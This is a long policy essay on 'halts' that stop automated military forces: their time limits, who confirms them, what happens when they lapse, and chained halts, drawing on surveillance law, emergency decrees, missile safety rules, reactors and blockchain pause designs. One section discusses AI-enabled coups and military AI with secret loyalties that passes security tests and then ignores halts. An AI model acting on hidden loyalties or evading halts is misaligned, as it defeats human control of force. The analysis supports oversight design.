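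The limit on surveillance without a judge's approval was 24 hours in the U.S. Code (1994), and Congress raised it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The longer limit gives lawyers more time to prepare, but it also lets surveillance run seven times as long without approval. The time limit on a halt could grow the same way if ratifiers kept asking for more time.

FISA also penalizes surveillance that no judge later approves. The government generally cannot use the results as evidence, and it can use information about Americans only with their consent or, with the attorney general's approval, where there is a threat of death or serious injury. A false halt has no equivalent, because nobody can restore the time the force spent idle.

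One part of the law divides confirmation among an agency head, the attorney general and a judge. When a foreign target of lawful surveillance abroad turns out to be in the United States, the head of an intelligence agency may continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours if a lapse would threaten someone's life or safety. The agency head must promptly notify the attorney general and request emergency authorization. If the attorney general grants it, the seven-day rule applies, and a judge must approve anything longer.

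Halts could follow the same pattern. The next commander up might be able to extend a halt by an hour, an officer outside the operation by six hours, and a civilian leader or committee for as long as necessary. Each level would have time to brief the next, and most technical faults would never reach the top. But a halt can lapse at any level. If each of three levels fails to answer 5% of the time, about 14% of the halts that need all three would lapse.

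### Britain's "made affirmative" procedure

Under the "made affirmative" procedure, a British minister can make regulations that take effect before Parliament votes on them. They lapse unless both Houses approve them within a fixed period. For urgent public health rules in England, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 sets the period at 28 days.

The 28 days do not include long parliamentary breaks. The health secretary made England's first COVID-19 lockdown regulations on March 26, 2020, the day after Parliament began its Easter break early. The House of Commons approved them on May 4 and the House of Lords on May 12, more than six weeks after they took effect. If the time limit on a halt also paused whenever the ratifier was unreachable, the ratifier's death would make the halt last indefinitely, which the lapse exists to prevent.

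Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers the gravest emergencies, regulations lapse seven days after the government lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away, it must return within five days. For halts, summoning whoever must confirm is a better model than pausing the deadline while they are away. In practice, this would mean alerting deputies until someone answers.

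Parliament normally has to accept or reject such regulations whole. A ratifier should have more freedom, for example to keep 200 suspect drones halted and release the other 4,800.

These Italian, American and British laws are good precedents for immediate notice, fixed deadlines and an outside decision-maker. They are much weaker precedents for restarting weapons when nobody answers, because the lapse of a detention, wiretap or lockdown restores people's ordinary freedom from the state, while the lapse of a halt allows machines to use force again.

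### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter rule for emergencies in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could use emergency powers on its own for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two months, but the next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and all later ones 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule: the first extension of a state of emergency needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%.

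Ackerman argues that governments get used to emergency powers and that a frightened majority may keep renewing them. Because the vote required for renewal rises, a growing minority can end the emergency without winning a majority.

The next table applies the rule to the nine-member committee, assuming this time that everyone votes.

| Extension | Yes votes needed | Justified halt passes this vote | False halt passes this vote |
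|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 98% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 91% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 44% | 0.04% |

If the members judge the evidence afresh each time, a halt that remains justified has only a 29% chance of surviving all four votes. If each vote required only a simple majority, that chance would be 92%, and a false halt would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. Since repeated simple majorities would end nearly all false halts, the effect of requiring larger majorities is mostly to end justified ones.

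Ackerman's rule looks better if members never change their minds. Under simple majorities, a false halt that won the first vote would then win every later vote, so 10% of false halts would last indefinitely, compared with 0.04% under Ackerman's rule. But more than half of justified halts would still fail by the fourth vote under Ackerman's rule. At that vote, an enemy would need to deceive or bribe only two of the nine members to restart the weapons.

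Ackerman designed the rule for powers that a government wants to keep. Commanders will usually want to end a halt because it takes away their weapons, so there is less need to make extensions difficult. The rule is a poor fit for a halt that lasts hours or days. It might suit halts that last for months, when the military has had time to fix the fault or replace the machines. It would also make more sense against an official who was using halts to keep the army idle during a coup.

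### Override by other missile crews

Minuteman launch crews can try to stop a launch without asking a superior. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two launch control centers must normally be able to monitor each missile site in their squadron and inhibit a launch from it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must immediately begin inhibiting the launch.

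The rules also require a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other centers time to notice and inhibit a launch command sent by only one center. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set the same minimum for two missile systems and a six-hour minimum for another. The timer suggests that a lone command might eventually take effect if nobody stopped it, which is hard to reconcile with the two-crew rule that Wiese describes. According to the National Park Service, the second vote could also come from an airborne command post.

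If a missile cannot respond to an inhibit command and is not already in a mode that prevents launch, personnel must lock it in a safe position by hand. A military could apply the same principle to drones, so that any drone unable to receive a halt order would lose its permission to fire.

But if one crew tries to inhibit an authorized launch, other crews can override it. Each squadron has five crews of two officers, and Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would therefore go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused to take part.

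This is override by peers rather than ratification by a superior. It is fast and still works if every general is dead. The other crews can check whether a launch order is authentic, but Knight-Boyle argues that they know almost nothing about why the president gave it and so cannot judge whether it is lawful. Peer override therefore prevents one crew from blocking a valid order but gives little protection against an authentic order that is illegal.

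Copying this rule for halts would be risky in a large force. Suppose any three of the 200 halt-holders could cancel a colleague's halt, and only five can see the fault. If each of the other 195 had just a 2% chance of wrongly canceling the halt, there would be a 75% chance that at least three did. Peer override would be safer if only holders watching the same machines could use it. Even then, it should probably be a backup for when no ratifier answers.

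### When the superior's own order is unlawful

Suppose a president orders drones to surround the legislature, and a duty officer halts them. If the president is also the person who must confirm the halt, it is almost useless, because the president can cancel it within seconds or wait for it to lapse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by the research organization Forethought, explains why this danger grows as machines replace soldiers. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check. Machines loyal to one person would remove that check. A coup would not require automating the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

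In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a rival power is threatening war, so a military rushes to train its robots. It teaches them to follow both the law and the head of state, but not which to put first. A halt-holder could be very useful here, because the officer could stop the robots while someone else decided whether an order was legal, without first having to prove that it wasn't.

American law already requires service members to disobey illegal orders, but they risk severe punishment if they refuse an order that turns out to be lawful. Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. According to Knight-Boyle, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Richard Nixon's behavior in 1974, told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs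 of Staff, asked officers to call him if a nuclear order came during the last days of President Trump's first term. Officers would not have been obliged to follow either request, so a halting power written into law would give them a firmer basis for refusing an order.

Even a short halt could affect whether a coup succeeds. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, 190 of its 300 members voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. A three-hour halt would have been just long enough for that vote. South Korea's Constitutional Court later said the vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders halfheartedly. Automated forces would have carried out the same orders without delay, so the assembly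 would have needed a halt to give it time to vote.

There are ways around a halt. Forethought describes military AI with secret loyalties, which could pass security tests and later act for a hidden master. Such systems might acknowledge a halt but ignore it. A leader planning a coup could also replace the halt-holders beforehand, which would be easier with 20 of them than with 200.

### An independent ratifier and automatic notice

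The most direct remedy is to bar people from confirming or canceling halts of orders they gave. Someone independent would decide instead, such as a judge or a committee of legislative leaders from more than one party. A defense secretary would be a weak choice because the president appoints the secretary and can usually fire one who disagrees.

Forethought suggests a related safeguard, in which orders to military AI would either pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. This would stop an unlawful order before the machines acted on it, but would also slow lawful orders. A halt delays only the orders that someone objects to, so commanders may find it more acceptable, but it does nothing if no one with the power to call a halt sees the order or dares to object.

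The main objection is that an independent ratifier divides command in war. Knight-Boyle makes a similar case against requiring a second official's consent to a nuclear launch. Giving an unelected official a veto would raise constitutional and democratic problems. The country might also be unable to respond to an attack if that official were dead or unreachable, or if the two officials could not agree.

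The objection about paralysis is weaker for a lapsing halt, because the machines restart if the independent ratifier is dead or does not respond. It still applies if the ratifier confirms a halt that the president believes will lose a battle. The constitutional objection is also serious, because the American president is commander-in-chief and it is doubtful that Congress could let a judge keep the president's forces idle in wartime. No court is known to have ruled on such an arrangement.

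Some proposals for checks on nuclear launch orders make an exception for wartime. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defense secretary certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Knight-Boyle objects that officials could argue over whether those conditions existed.

Who ratifies a halt could depend on a simpler test, the location of the machines. An independent ratifier would decide only on halts of machines inside the country's territory, where a coup would take place. Commanders abroad would keep their usual superiors as ratifiers. A drone already tracks its position, so nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether the country was under attack. The test would work badly during an invasion, when the army is fighting at home, but that is rare for most countries. Exempting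 air defenses would reduce the danger, and few coups would depend on them.

Automatic notice to legislators or courts is a milder remedy. The command system would send them every halt notice when it notifies the ratifier, just as FISA requires the attorney general to tell a judge immediately. The War Powers Resolution, by contrast, gives the president 48 hours to report to Congress. The recipients would have no power over the machines, so command would remain undivided. At the rates in the earlier example, they would receive only about three notices a year.

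Notice is useful only if the recipients can act on it before the halt lapses. South Korea's legislators had a constitutional power to end martial law and used it within hours. A court that needed a week to schedule a hearing could not help if the halt lapsed sooner. A leaked notice could reveal military plans, so the first message might contain only the time, the halt-holder's name and whether the machines were at home or abroad.

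A leader who controlled the government could try to abolish all of these safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that they are still worth having, partly because other powerful people may resist their removal and partly because some leaders will attempt a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. Regular test notices would make it harder to remove the safeguards secretly. If a judge and several legislators received one every Monday, they would know within a week if someone had switched the system off.

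## What happens when the time runs out

In its basic form, a lapsing halt ends with the machines automatically resuming operations. A military could instead write the rule so that the force becomes eligible to resume when the time runs out but stays halted until someone gives a new order, or so that the decision passes to another authority.

### The case for each ending

The machines resume automatically so that a lack of response can't leave the state disarmed. If a halt stayed in force until someone answered, an enemy could kill the person who confirms halts, trick an officer into calling one, and leave 5,000 machines idle during the invasion that followed. An enemy who knew this would have more reason to attack the command post first. With automatic resumption, this tactic can idle the machines for at most one halt period.

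The automatic lapse also limits how long a junior officer can keep a halt in place that superiors would refuse. Suppose a captain thinks a campaign is a mistake and knows that the general would cancel any halt called on that ground. The captain can wait to call one until the general is out of contact on a long flight. A halt that lapses after three hours would end during the flight, but one that needs an order to end it would last until the general had landed and been briefed.

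The argument for requiring a fresh order is that waiting doesn't fix the problem that prompted the halt. A target list that was wrong at noon is still wrong at three o'clock if nobody has replaced it, and a general's failure to confirm the halt doesn't show that anybody has. Restarting weapons is also a decision to use force, which nobody makes if the weapons resume automatically. If the drones then hit a hospital, the person who halted them had tried to stop them and the general never saw the notice, so it is hard to hold either responsible.

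A fresh-order rule can easily become a persistent halt in practice. To keep the two distinct, the rule could allow more people to restart the machines once the window ends. Only a senior officer could end the halt before then, but afterwards each local commander could restart the machines under their own control without waiting for that officer.

As an invented example, suppose 50 local commanders have 100 machines each, and the command post can reach 90% of them when the window closes. A commander who checks before restarting finds a real fault 60% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. Then 90% of the force goes back to work after a false halt, but only 36%, or 1,800 machines, after a justified one, compared with all 5,000 under automatic resumption. The benefit disappears if the commanders restart without checking.

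If the ratifier doesn't answer in time, authority can pass to a deputy or another headquarters to judge the halt on its merits. This treats silence as a sign that something has happened to the ratifier rather than as a decision about the halt. If the last successor doesn't answer either, the machines must still resume or stay stopped, so a transfer only makes that choice less common. Each successor who gets an hour to decide may also add an hour to a false halt.

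### Oktenli's rule for regaining permission

Burak Oktenli makes the most detailed argument against automatic resumption in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute on weapons with degraded information. Oktenli's principle is "contract immediately, but recover deliberately".

In his example, a loitering munition loses its datalink, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as soon as a reading crosses back over the threshold, an enemy can control when the weapon may fire by controlling the jamming.

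Engineers deal with similar problems with hysteresis, which means that a system switches back at a different point from the one where it switched over. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, because a single threshold would make it keep switching on and off. Oktenli calls the equivalent fault in a weapon "permission flapping". He wants one failed condition to remove a permission at once, but restoring it to require evidence that lasts, independent confirmation, new operator input, or some combination of these.

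Suppose a jammer runs for 50 seconds of every minute. A weapon that recovers after one second without jamming can fire for about nine seconds of each minute, at moments the enemy picks. A weapon that needs 30 consecutive seconds without jamming never recovers. But the enemy can keep that second weapon idle with a one-second burst every 30 seconds, which takes much less effort than jamming almost continuously.

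Oktenli expects the objection that jamming would create a safe area for the enemy. He answers that leaving permissions unchanged wouldn't defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon fire under uncertainty. He would allow attacks on some kinds of target to continue if several independent onboard sensors agree. His position is convincing for a munition flying near civilians, where a wrong strike is worse than a missed one, but less so for the last gun defending a ship. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defense facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule.

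The recovery rule has four parts. First, the designers list the conditions a weapon must meet before each kind of action, such as having a working sensor, a confirmed target identity and a position within set boundaries. Second, they write separate tests for losing a permission and regaining it, so that one clean image does not cancel out thirty seconds of bad ones. Third, a recovered permission remains valid only for the evidence it was based on, and ends if the target track, the software version or the navigation fix changes before the weapon fires. Fourth, testers attack the recovery process to see whether they can make a weapon regain permission too early or act on outdated evidence.

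Tying permission to current evidence is especially useful after a long halt. A truck that was moving at 50 kilometers an hour when the halt began could be 150 kilometers away three hours later, with another vehicle parked in its place. Even a drone that followed the right truck throughout may have failed to detect that the truck picked up wounded people. When a halt lapses, the drones should therefore regain at most permission to search for targets. Each would have to identify its target again before attacking.

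The expiry of a time limit would fail Oktenli's tests, because the passage of time is not evidence that anything has improved. But his argument assumes there was a fault to recover from, and in a false halt the machines' information was sound all along. Because the weapons cannot distinguish false halts from justified ones, the argument is strongest where most halts are justified. In the example used to set the time limit, only one in five halts was justified.

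In his June article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposed a time limit with the opposite default. Before a high-stakes action, a weapon would wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorization came. It could still take low-stakes, reversible actions on its own, such as collecting more sensor data. A military could combine this with a lapsing halt. When the halt lapsed, drones would resume patrolling on their own, but a strike near civilians would still need a person's approval. Interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles could resume fully. The military would not have to choose one outcome for the whole force, but somebody would have to classify the weapons and missions beforehand.

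### Reactors and firing ranges

Nuclear power plants use the fresh-order rule. When instruments detect a dangerous condition, the reactor "trips," meaning that control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The reactor does not restart when the readings return to normal. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that American regulations apply to reactor safety systems, requires "deliberate operator action" to return those systems to normal. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, federal rules forbid restarting it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives permission.

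Even a deliberate restart can go wrong if nobody understands why the machine stopped. On February 22, 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Nobody noticed, because an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. The plant restarted, and three days later the automatic shutdown failed again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then told plants to show that they analyzed every unplanned shutdown before restarting. Automatic resumption after a military halt would build the Salem mistake into the system, because the weapons would restart whether or not anyone knew what had gone wrong.

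After a cease-fire on a US Army firing range, shooters may not start again until the people running the range decide that it is safe. Artillery crews use a similar rule in both combat and training. Anyone who sees something unsafe can call "check firing", and the crew stops firing until it hears "cancel check firing".

The artillery rule shows that a stop can last until someone clears it, even when an enemy is present. But it usually stops only a few guns, their crews are normally in contact with the people who stopped them, and other guns may be able to take over. None of these conditions holds when one order halts 5,000 machines and jamming then cuts off the person who could release them.

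When a nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, other plants can usually supply the missing electricity, and the operators can take days to find the cause. No opponent is waiting to exploit the shutdown, but in war an enemy may attack because the machines have stopped, and may first prevent anyone from restarting them.

Even a reactor is not always safe once it stops, because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three melted down. Halted air defenses would similarly need something else to protect them and the people they defend.

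These civilian and training rules therefore support requiring a fresh order where machines can safely wait for one, as on a peacetime patrol. They offer little guidance for a force under attack.

### The six-hour prompt

The six-hour prompt for Minuteman crews is a working example of transferring authority when time runs out. If a crew doesn't answer within ten minutes, the missiles start listening for an airborne command post. But according to The War Zone, the missiles still need a valid launch code from outside to launch.

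There may also be nobody aboard an aircraft to take over. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, said in 2020 that no airborne command posts were flying to respond to a missed prompt. He said continued silence would escalate the inquiry. A halt rule that transfers authority would need a successor who is already on watch, or the transfer would only add a delay.

If a crew died just after answering a prompt, it could take six hours and ten minutes for the missiles' system to register the loss. That delay is tolerable for weapons that sit in silos for decades, but it is more than twice as long as a three-hour window for confirming a halt. A command post would have to check on its ratifier every few minutes. It would then often know before a halt began that the ratifier was out of contact, and could send the notice straight to a deputy.

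The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation if its leaders were dead. The War Zone quotes a 1993 New York Times story that described the system as automatic once officials had switched it on in a crisis. In that account, it would send launch signals only if both sensors detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and communications with the top commanders had broken. In a later account by the journalist David Hoffman, the decision passed instead to three duty officers in a deep bunker.

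A halt could use the same kind of double condition. If the ratifier was silent, the weapons would resume by themselves only if other sensors showed an attack under way. Otherwise they would stay stopped until someone checked them. An enemy would then gain much less by silencing the ratifier before invading. But the sensors might be part of the fault. If a radar mistook airliners for bombers, an officer might halt the air defenses, and the same radar could then restart them by reporting an attack.

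### Who gains when the ratifier is silent

A ratifier may be silent because of jamming or death, or on purpose. The table compares what an enemy or a dishonest official would gain from each kind of silence.

| Reason for silence | Automatic resumption | Fresh order from any local commander | Transfer to another authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy jamming | An idle force for one window | An idle force until the order gets through | An idle force until a successor answers |
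| Enemy kills the ratifier | An idle force for one window | An idle force until a commander checks and restarts it | Little, unless the successor dies too |
| Ratifier secretly wants the force idle | One window, and more only by signing a confirmation | A longer halt without signing anything | Little, unless the successor is in on it |
| Ratifier secretly supports an unlawful order | The machines resume without the ratifier signing anything | Nothing until somebody orders the restart | Little, unless the successor is in on it |

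As the last two rows suggest, a dishonest ratifier can get whatever outcome silence produces without signing anything. If silence restarts the force, a general who supports a coup can let the halt on the plotters' drones lapse and later claim to have been asleep. If silence keeps the force idle, a general working for a foreign power can leave the country's defenses idle in the same way. Transferring authority is the best protection against both, provided the ratifier doesn't choose the successor.

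The first two rows also leave out the case where an enemy caused the fault. Suppose hackers have corrupted the target list so that the drones attack friendly troops, and a halt-holder notices and stops them. The hackers want the force to restart, and under automatic resumption they only have to jam the ratifier's communications until the window closes. The same enemy might want the machines idle one day and running another, so no ending is safe against every attack.

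When nobody answers, the choice between automatic resumption and a fresh order depends partly on how long it would take a commander to check the machines and restart them. Call this *T* hours after the window closes. The other symbols are those used to set the window, so *q* is again the chance that the halt was justified. Automatic resumption then causes an average loss of *qH*. Waiting for an order causes an average loss of (1 − *q*)*cT*, because a false halt goes on for *T* more hours. The fresh order is better if:

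*T* < *qH* / ((1 − *q*)*c*)

With *q* at 0.2, *c* at 10 and *H* at 1,000, the limit is 25 hours. It rises to 125 hours with the crisis values used earlier, and falls to two and a half hours in combat and 75 minutes for air defenses under attack. The formula assumes that the commander finds any real fault before giving the order. Its results support ending halts differently at different alert levels, with a fresh order in peacetime and automatic resumption for defenses under fire.

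### The 60-day limit on American wars

The War Powers Resolution shows what can happen when nothing enforces a time limit. Congress passed the law over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president must then end the operation within 60 days of when the report arrives or falls due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has declared war or authorized the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* stresses that the limit takes effect without a vote in Congress.

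Under the War Powers Resolution, the president is supposed to stop using force after 60 days if Congress has not authorized it. By contrast, a halted automated force may resume if the higher authority does not confirm the halt. But the 60-day limit does not physically disable any weapons, and in practice the president decides whether their own permission to use force has expired.

The American operation in Libya reached its 60th day on May 20, 2011, and continued. On June 15, the Obama administration told Congress that the 60-day limit did not apply. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, pointed out that the law never defines "hostilities". He argued that Libya did not qualify because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. He also warned that an overly mechanical reading of the law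 could cut off operations that needed more flexibility.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had taken the opposite view, according to Just Security. Koh's written answers to the same Senate committee also made the argument look weak. In *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), he accepted that US forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya under international law. But the House committee that drafted the 1973 law had chosen "hostilities" because it thought the word somewhat broader than "armed conflict".

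Congress neither approved the operation nor stopped it. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leaders of both chambers said publicly that the administration was within the law. On June 24, the House voted down a resolution to authorize the operation and then a bill to restrict its funding. NATO's campaign continued until the end of October.

The war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 was a much larger test. President Trump reported it to Congress on March 2, which put the limit at May 1. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) describes a letter Trump sent on May 1, which stated that hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7. But the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 it had fired on an Iranian ship and disabled its engine. A letter to Trump posted on Senator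 Kaine's website argued that the blockade itself counted as hostilities.

Congress took no action on the day. The Senate had rejected a withdrawal resolution 50 to 47 on April 30, and Washington Examiner's *Trump tells Congress on 60th day of Iran conflict* (2026) reported that both chambers were in recess. Senators rejected another resolution 50 to 49 on May 13. Free Malaysia Today's *US Senate backs Trump on Iran war despite deadline lapse* (2026) counted it as the seventh failed attempt.

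In June, both chambers voted to direct the president to withdraw, for the first time under the 1973 law, according to Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. The Senate margin was 50 to 48, and the resolution lacked the force of law, according to The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026). The 1973 law had allowed Congress to order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision cast serious doubt on such orders. The law was meant to end a war that a majority would not support, but a binding resolution to end one now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

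Fighting resumed on July 7. The administration saw its new report to Congress as the start of another 60-day period (Zengerle (2026), in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*). Counted from the report's deadline, that period would have ended on September 7. On September 24, the Senate voted 50 to 49 against a resolution to stop the war until Congress authorized it (Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*).

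Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026) calls the 60-day limit a "toothless milestone". Anderson thinks the limit has more effect than that, because presidents have adjusted the pace and scope of operations so that they can claim to comply, and Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, switched her vote on April 30 explicitly because of the limit. Anderson also expects the risk of lawsuits and the need for money from Congress to grow as a war goes on. The limit did not end the war, but it may have made the war politically harder to continue.

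A rule requiring a fresh order to end a halt would be open to the same kind of evasion if it relied only on commanders' obedience to keep the machines off. A commander who wanted to restart them could say that the mission had changed or that the drones were only defending themselves. Hegseth made a similar distinction in May, when he called a new naval operation in the Strait of Hormuz "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign. A lock that each machine checks for itself would leave less room for such claims, though people could still dispute what the lock should cover. Automatic resumption is easier to enforce because most commanders want their weapons back.

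An automated force could also make the 60-day limit easier to avoid. In November 2025, an administration official argued that the law did not cover American strikes on suspected drug boats because drones carried out most of them, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. Just Security quotes this argument and rejects it. If the official's reading prevailed, a force made up entirely of drones might fight for years without starting the 60 days.

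Just Security recommends defining "hostilities", shortening the time limit and cutting off funds automatically when it expires. An automatic cutoff would be the closest legal equivalent to a lock on the weapons. It would also make Koh's warning about inflexible limits more important, because a sudden loss of funds could endanger troops in the field. The law's 30 extra days for a safe withdrawal are a sensible answer to that danger. A lapsing halt needs a similar allowance when it ends, because technicians may be working on the drones and friendly troops may have moved in front of them. A ten-minute warning before the weapons resume would give people time to get clear.

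## Repeated and chained halts

If a halt lapses at 17:00, another official may be able to start a new one at 17:01. Chained halts are successive halts, by one or several halt-holders, that together last longer than the time limit for a single halt. Because the limit applies to each halt separately, it does not cap the total time the force stays idle.

### How the hours add up

Suppose *k* halt-holders may each call one halt of *W* hours, and the ratifier neither confirms nor cancels any of them. If each holder waits for the previous halt to lapse, together they can pause the force for:

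*k* × *W* hours

With a five-hour window, ten colluding holders can stop the invented force for 50 hours, and all 200 could stop it for 1,000 hours, nearly six weeks. One thief with ten stolen credentials could also stop it for 50 hours. If holders may call as many halts as they like, one person can keep the force idle indefinitely.

Halts called at the same moment should run concurrently. If ten officers react to one rumor at noon and each order has an end time of 17:00, the force resumes at 17:00. But if the software adds five hours to the current end time whenever a new order arrives, the same ten officers stop the force for 50 hours without meaning to.

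A superior who is watching can cancel each halt, but if holders can repeat their halts without limit, the superior has to keep canceling them and will eventually want the power to suspend a holder. A superior who is giving unlawful orders would also want that power.

Officers sometimes chain halts in good faith. If the target list is still wrong and the general is still out of contact when the first halt lapses, another officer who saw the fault has good reason to call a second. Five such witnesses could gain 25 hours to replace the list.

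On the figures used earlier, with one real problem a year, at least two of its five witnesses would call halts about once every two years. Two independent mistakes among the 200 holders would fall within a day of each other only about once in 60 years. A second halt within a day is therefore almost always justified if holders are honest and rely on separate evidence. The reasons to limit second halts are that holders might collude, have their credentials stolen or act on the same rumor.

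### Optimism's three-month pause

The clearest published rules on chained pauses come from Optimism, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum. A pause stops customers from withdrawing money through the bridge between the two networks. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* lets either the Guardian or the Pause Deputy start a pause. Of the two, only the Guardian, a role that Optimism's Security Council fills, can end or renew one. The Guardian can also dismiss the deputy at any time.

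Optimism's *Superchain Configuration* describes a software pause that expires after 7,884,000 seconds, about three months, and can't be repeated until the Guardian resets the mechanism. The software stores the time when a pause starts and rejects any new pause while that record exists. The record remains after a pause expires, but the software erases it if the Guardian ends the pause early. The same distinction makes sense for military halts, because a cancellation shows that a superior is present and could cancel again, whereas a lapse may mean that nobody is in charge.

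However, a pause on Optimism can cover one chain or every chain, and the system records the two kinds separately. Someone can pause a single chain and then, shortly before that pause expires, pause them all, which keeps the first chain paused for six months. The designers knew this, since Kelvin, in *Upgrade 16 Proposal*, a 2025 plan from the developer OP Labs, describes six months as the maximum. He also notes that L2BEAT, a group that rates such networks, helped choose the three-month figure. Under the previous rules, a quarter of the Security Council could prolong a pause indefinitely by refusing to end it, but an indefinite pause now needs approval from at least three quarters.

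The invented force would have the same gap if each holder could call one halt for an area and another for the whole force. Ten holders could then stop the drones in one area for 100 hours. To close the gap, each drone could count all its paused hours, whatever the scope of the order. With leases, a drone cannot distinguish a halt from jamming, so the command post would have to keep the count.

*Optimism Security Review* (Smith, MiloTruck and Goiriz, 2025) describes a related flaw. The function for extending a pause did not check that a pause existed, so the Guardian could use it to start one. The reviewers gave this their mildest rating, "informational", because the Guardian could start a pause anyway. Optimism fixed the flaw by making the function fail if there is no stored start time.

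The flaw would matter more in a military where different people start and confirm halts. Someone with the power to confirm halts but not to call them could cause one by "confirming" a halt that never happened. Late confirmations raise a similar problem. Optimism keeps its record of a pause after the pause expires, so its published rules appear to let the Guardian extend a pause that has already lapsed. If jamming delayed a general's confirmation until 17:10, a similar rule would stop the drones again ten minutes after they resumed. The rule for halts has to specify whether a late confirmation counts.

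Smith and colleagues also found that a software upgrade could accidentally end a pause. The pause applied to the address of the contract that held a chain's money, so changing that address left the chain unpaused. Optimism fixed this by blocking address changes during a pause. Similarly, a commander might free halted drones by transferring them to a new unit if the halt order named only the old one.

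ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum, had a more serious version of the problem. Its 12-member security council could freeze the network for up to seven days with nine signatures, or for up to 12 hours with a required number that could be as low as one. The designers intended the council to use this power only once between software upgrades. But the security firm OpenZeppelin (2024) found that the code did not enforce the limit, so a malicious or hijacked council could have kept the network frozen by repeating its orders. That version had also removed a waiting period between freezes. ZKsync then fixed the flaw.

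### Italian decree-laws

Governments have also used repetition to get around legal time limits. Under Article 77 of Italy's constitution, the government can issue a decree with the force of law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. If Parliament does not convert the decree into an ordinary law within 60 days, the decree loses its effect from the start.

Italian governments avoided this limit by reissuing decrees that parliament had not converted. They issued 259 decree-laws in 1993, 327 in 1994 and 296 in 1995 (Chinni 2012, *La decretazione d'urgenza tra abusi e controlli*). Many were reissues. Governments reissued one decree on medicines 14 times (Simoncini 2006, *Tendenze recenti della decretazione d'urgenza in Italia*).

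The Constitutional Court ruled against the practice in October 1996, in a case about waste disposal. The government had kept the disputed provision in force since January 1994 through an unbroken series of decrees, for about 17 times the 60-day limit. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 360/1996* (1996) held that the government could neither break the limit nor get around it. A new decree needed substantially different content or new extraordinary grounds, and parliament's failure to convert the old one in time was not such a ground.

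Governments almost stopped reissuing decrees after the ruling, although Chinni stresses that they kept overusing new ones. A ban on repeating halts could similarly reduce repeats without reducing the number of halts on new grounds.

The Italian court had struggled to review reissued decrees because each usually expired before the court could rule. Earlier in 1996, it solved this by letting a challenge to an expired provision carry over to an identical one in a later decree. A five-hour halt would expire far sooner than a decree, so whoever applies a limit on repetition has to look at the whole chain of halts.

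### Ordinances in Bihar

An Indian state governor can issue an ordinance, a temporary law, while the state legislature is not in session. The ordinance lapses six weeks after the legislature reassembles and can last at most about seven and a half months. The state of Bihar kept its ordinances in force much longer by reissuing them after each legislative session.

D.C. Wadhwa, an economics professor, counted 256 ordinances that Bihar issued between 1967 and 1981. Of these, 197 lasted more than a year and 59 more than five years. The governor reissued one on sugarcane 39 times, which kept it in force for about 14 years, and reissued 54 ordinances on August 26, 1973. The Supreme Court of India's *Dr. D.C. Wadhwa & Ors. vs. State of Bihar & Ors* (1986) reproduces a circular in which the government told officials to have ordinances reissued before they expired and said that unchanged ordinances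 did not need the cabinet's approval. This made it easier to repeat an ordinance than to amend one. A repeated halt should get more scrutiny than the first.

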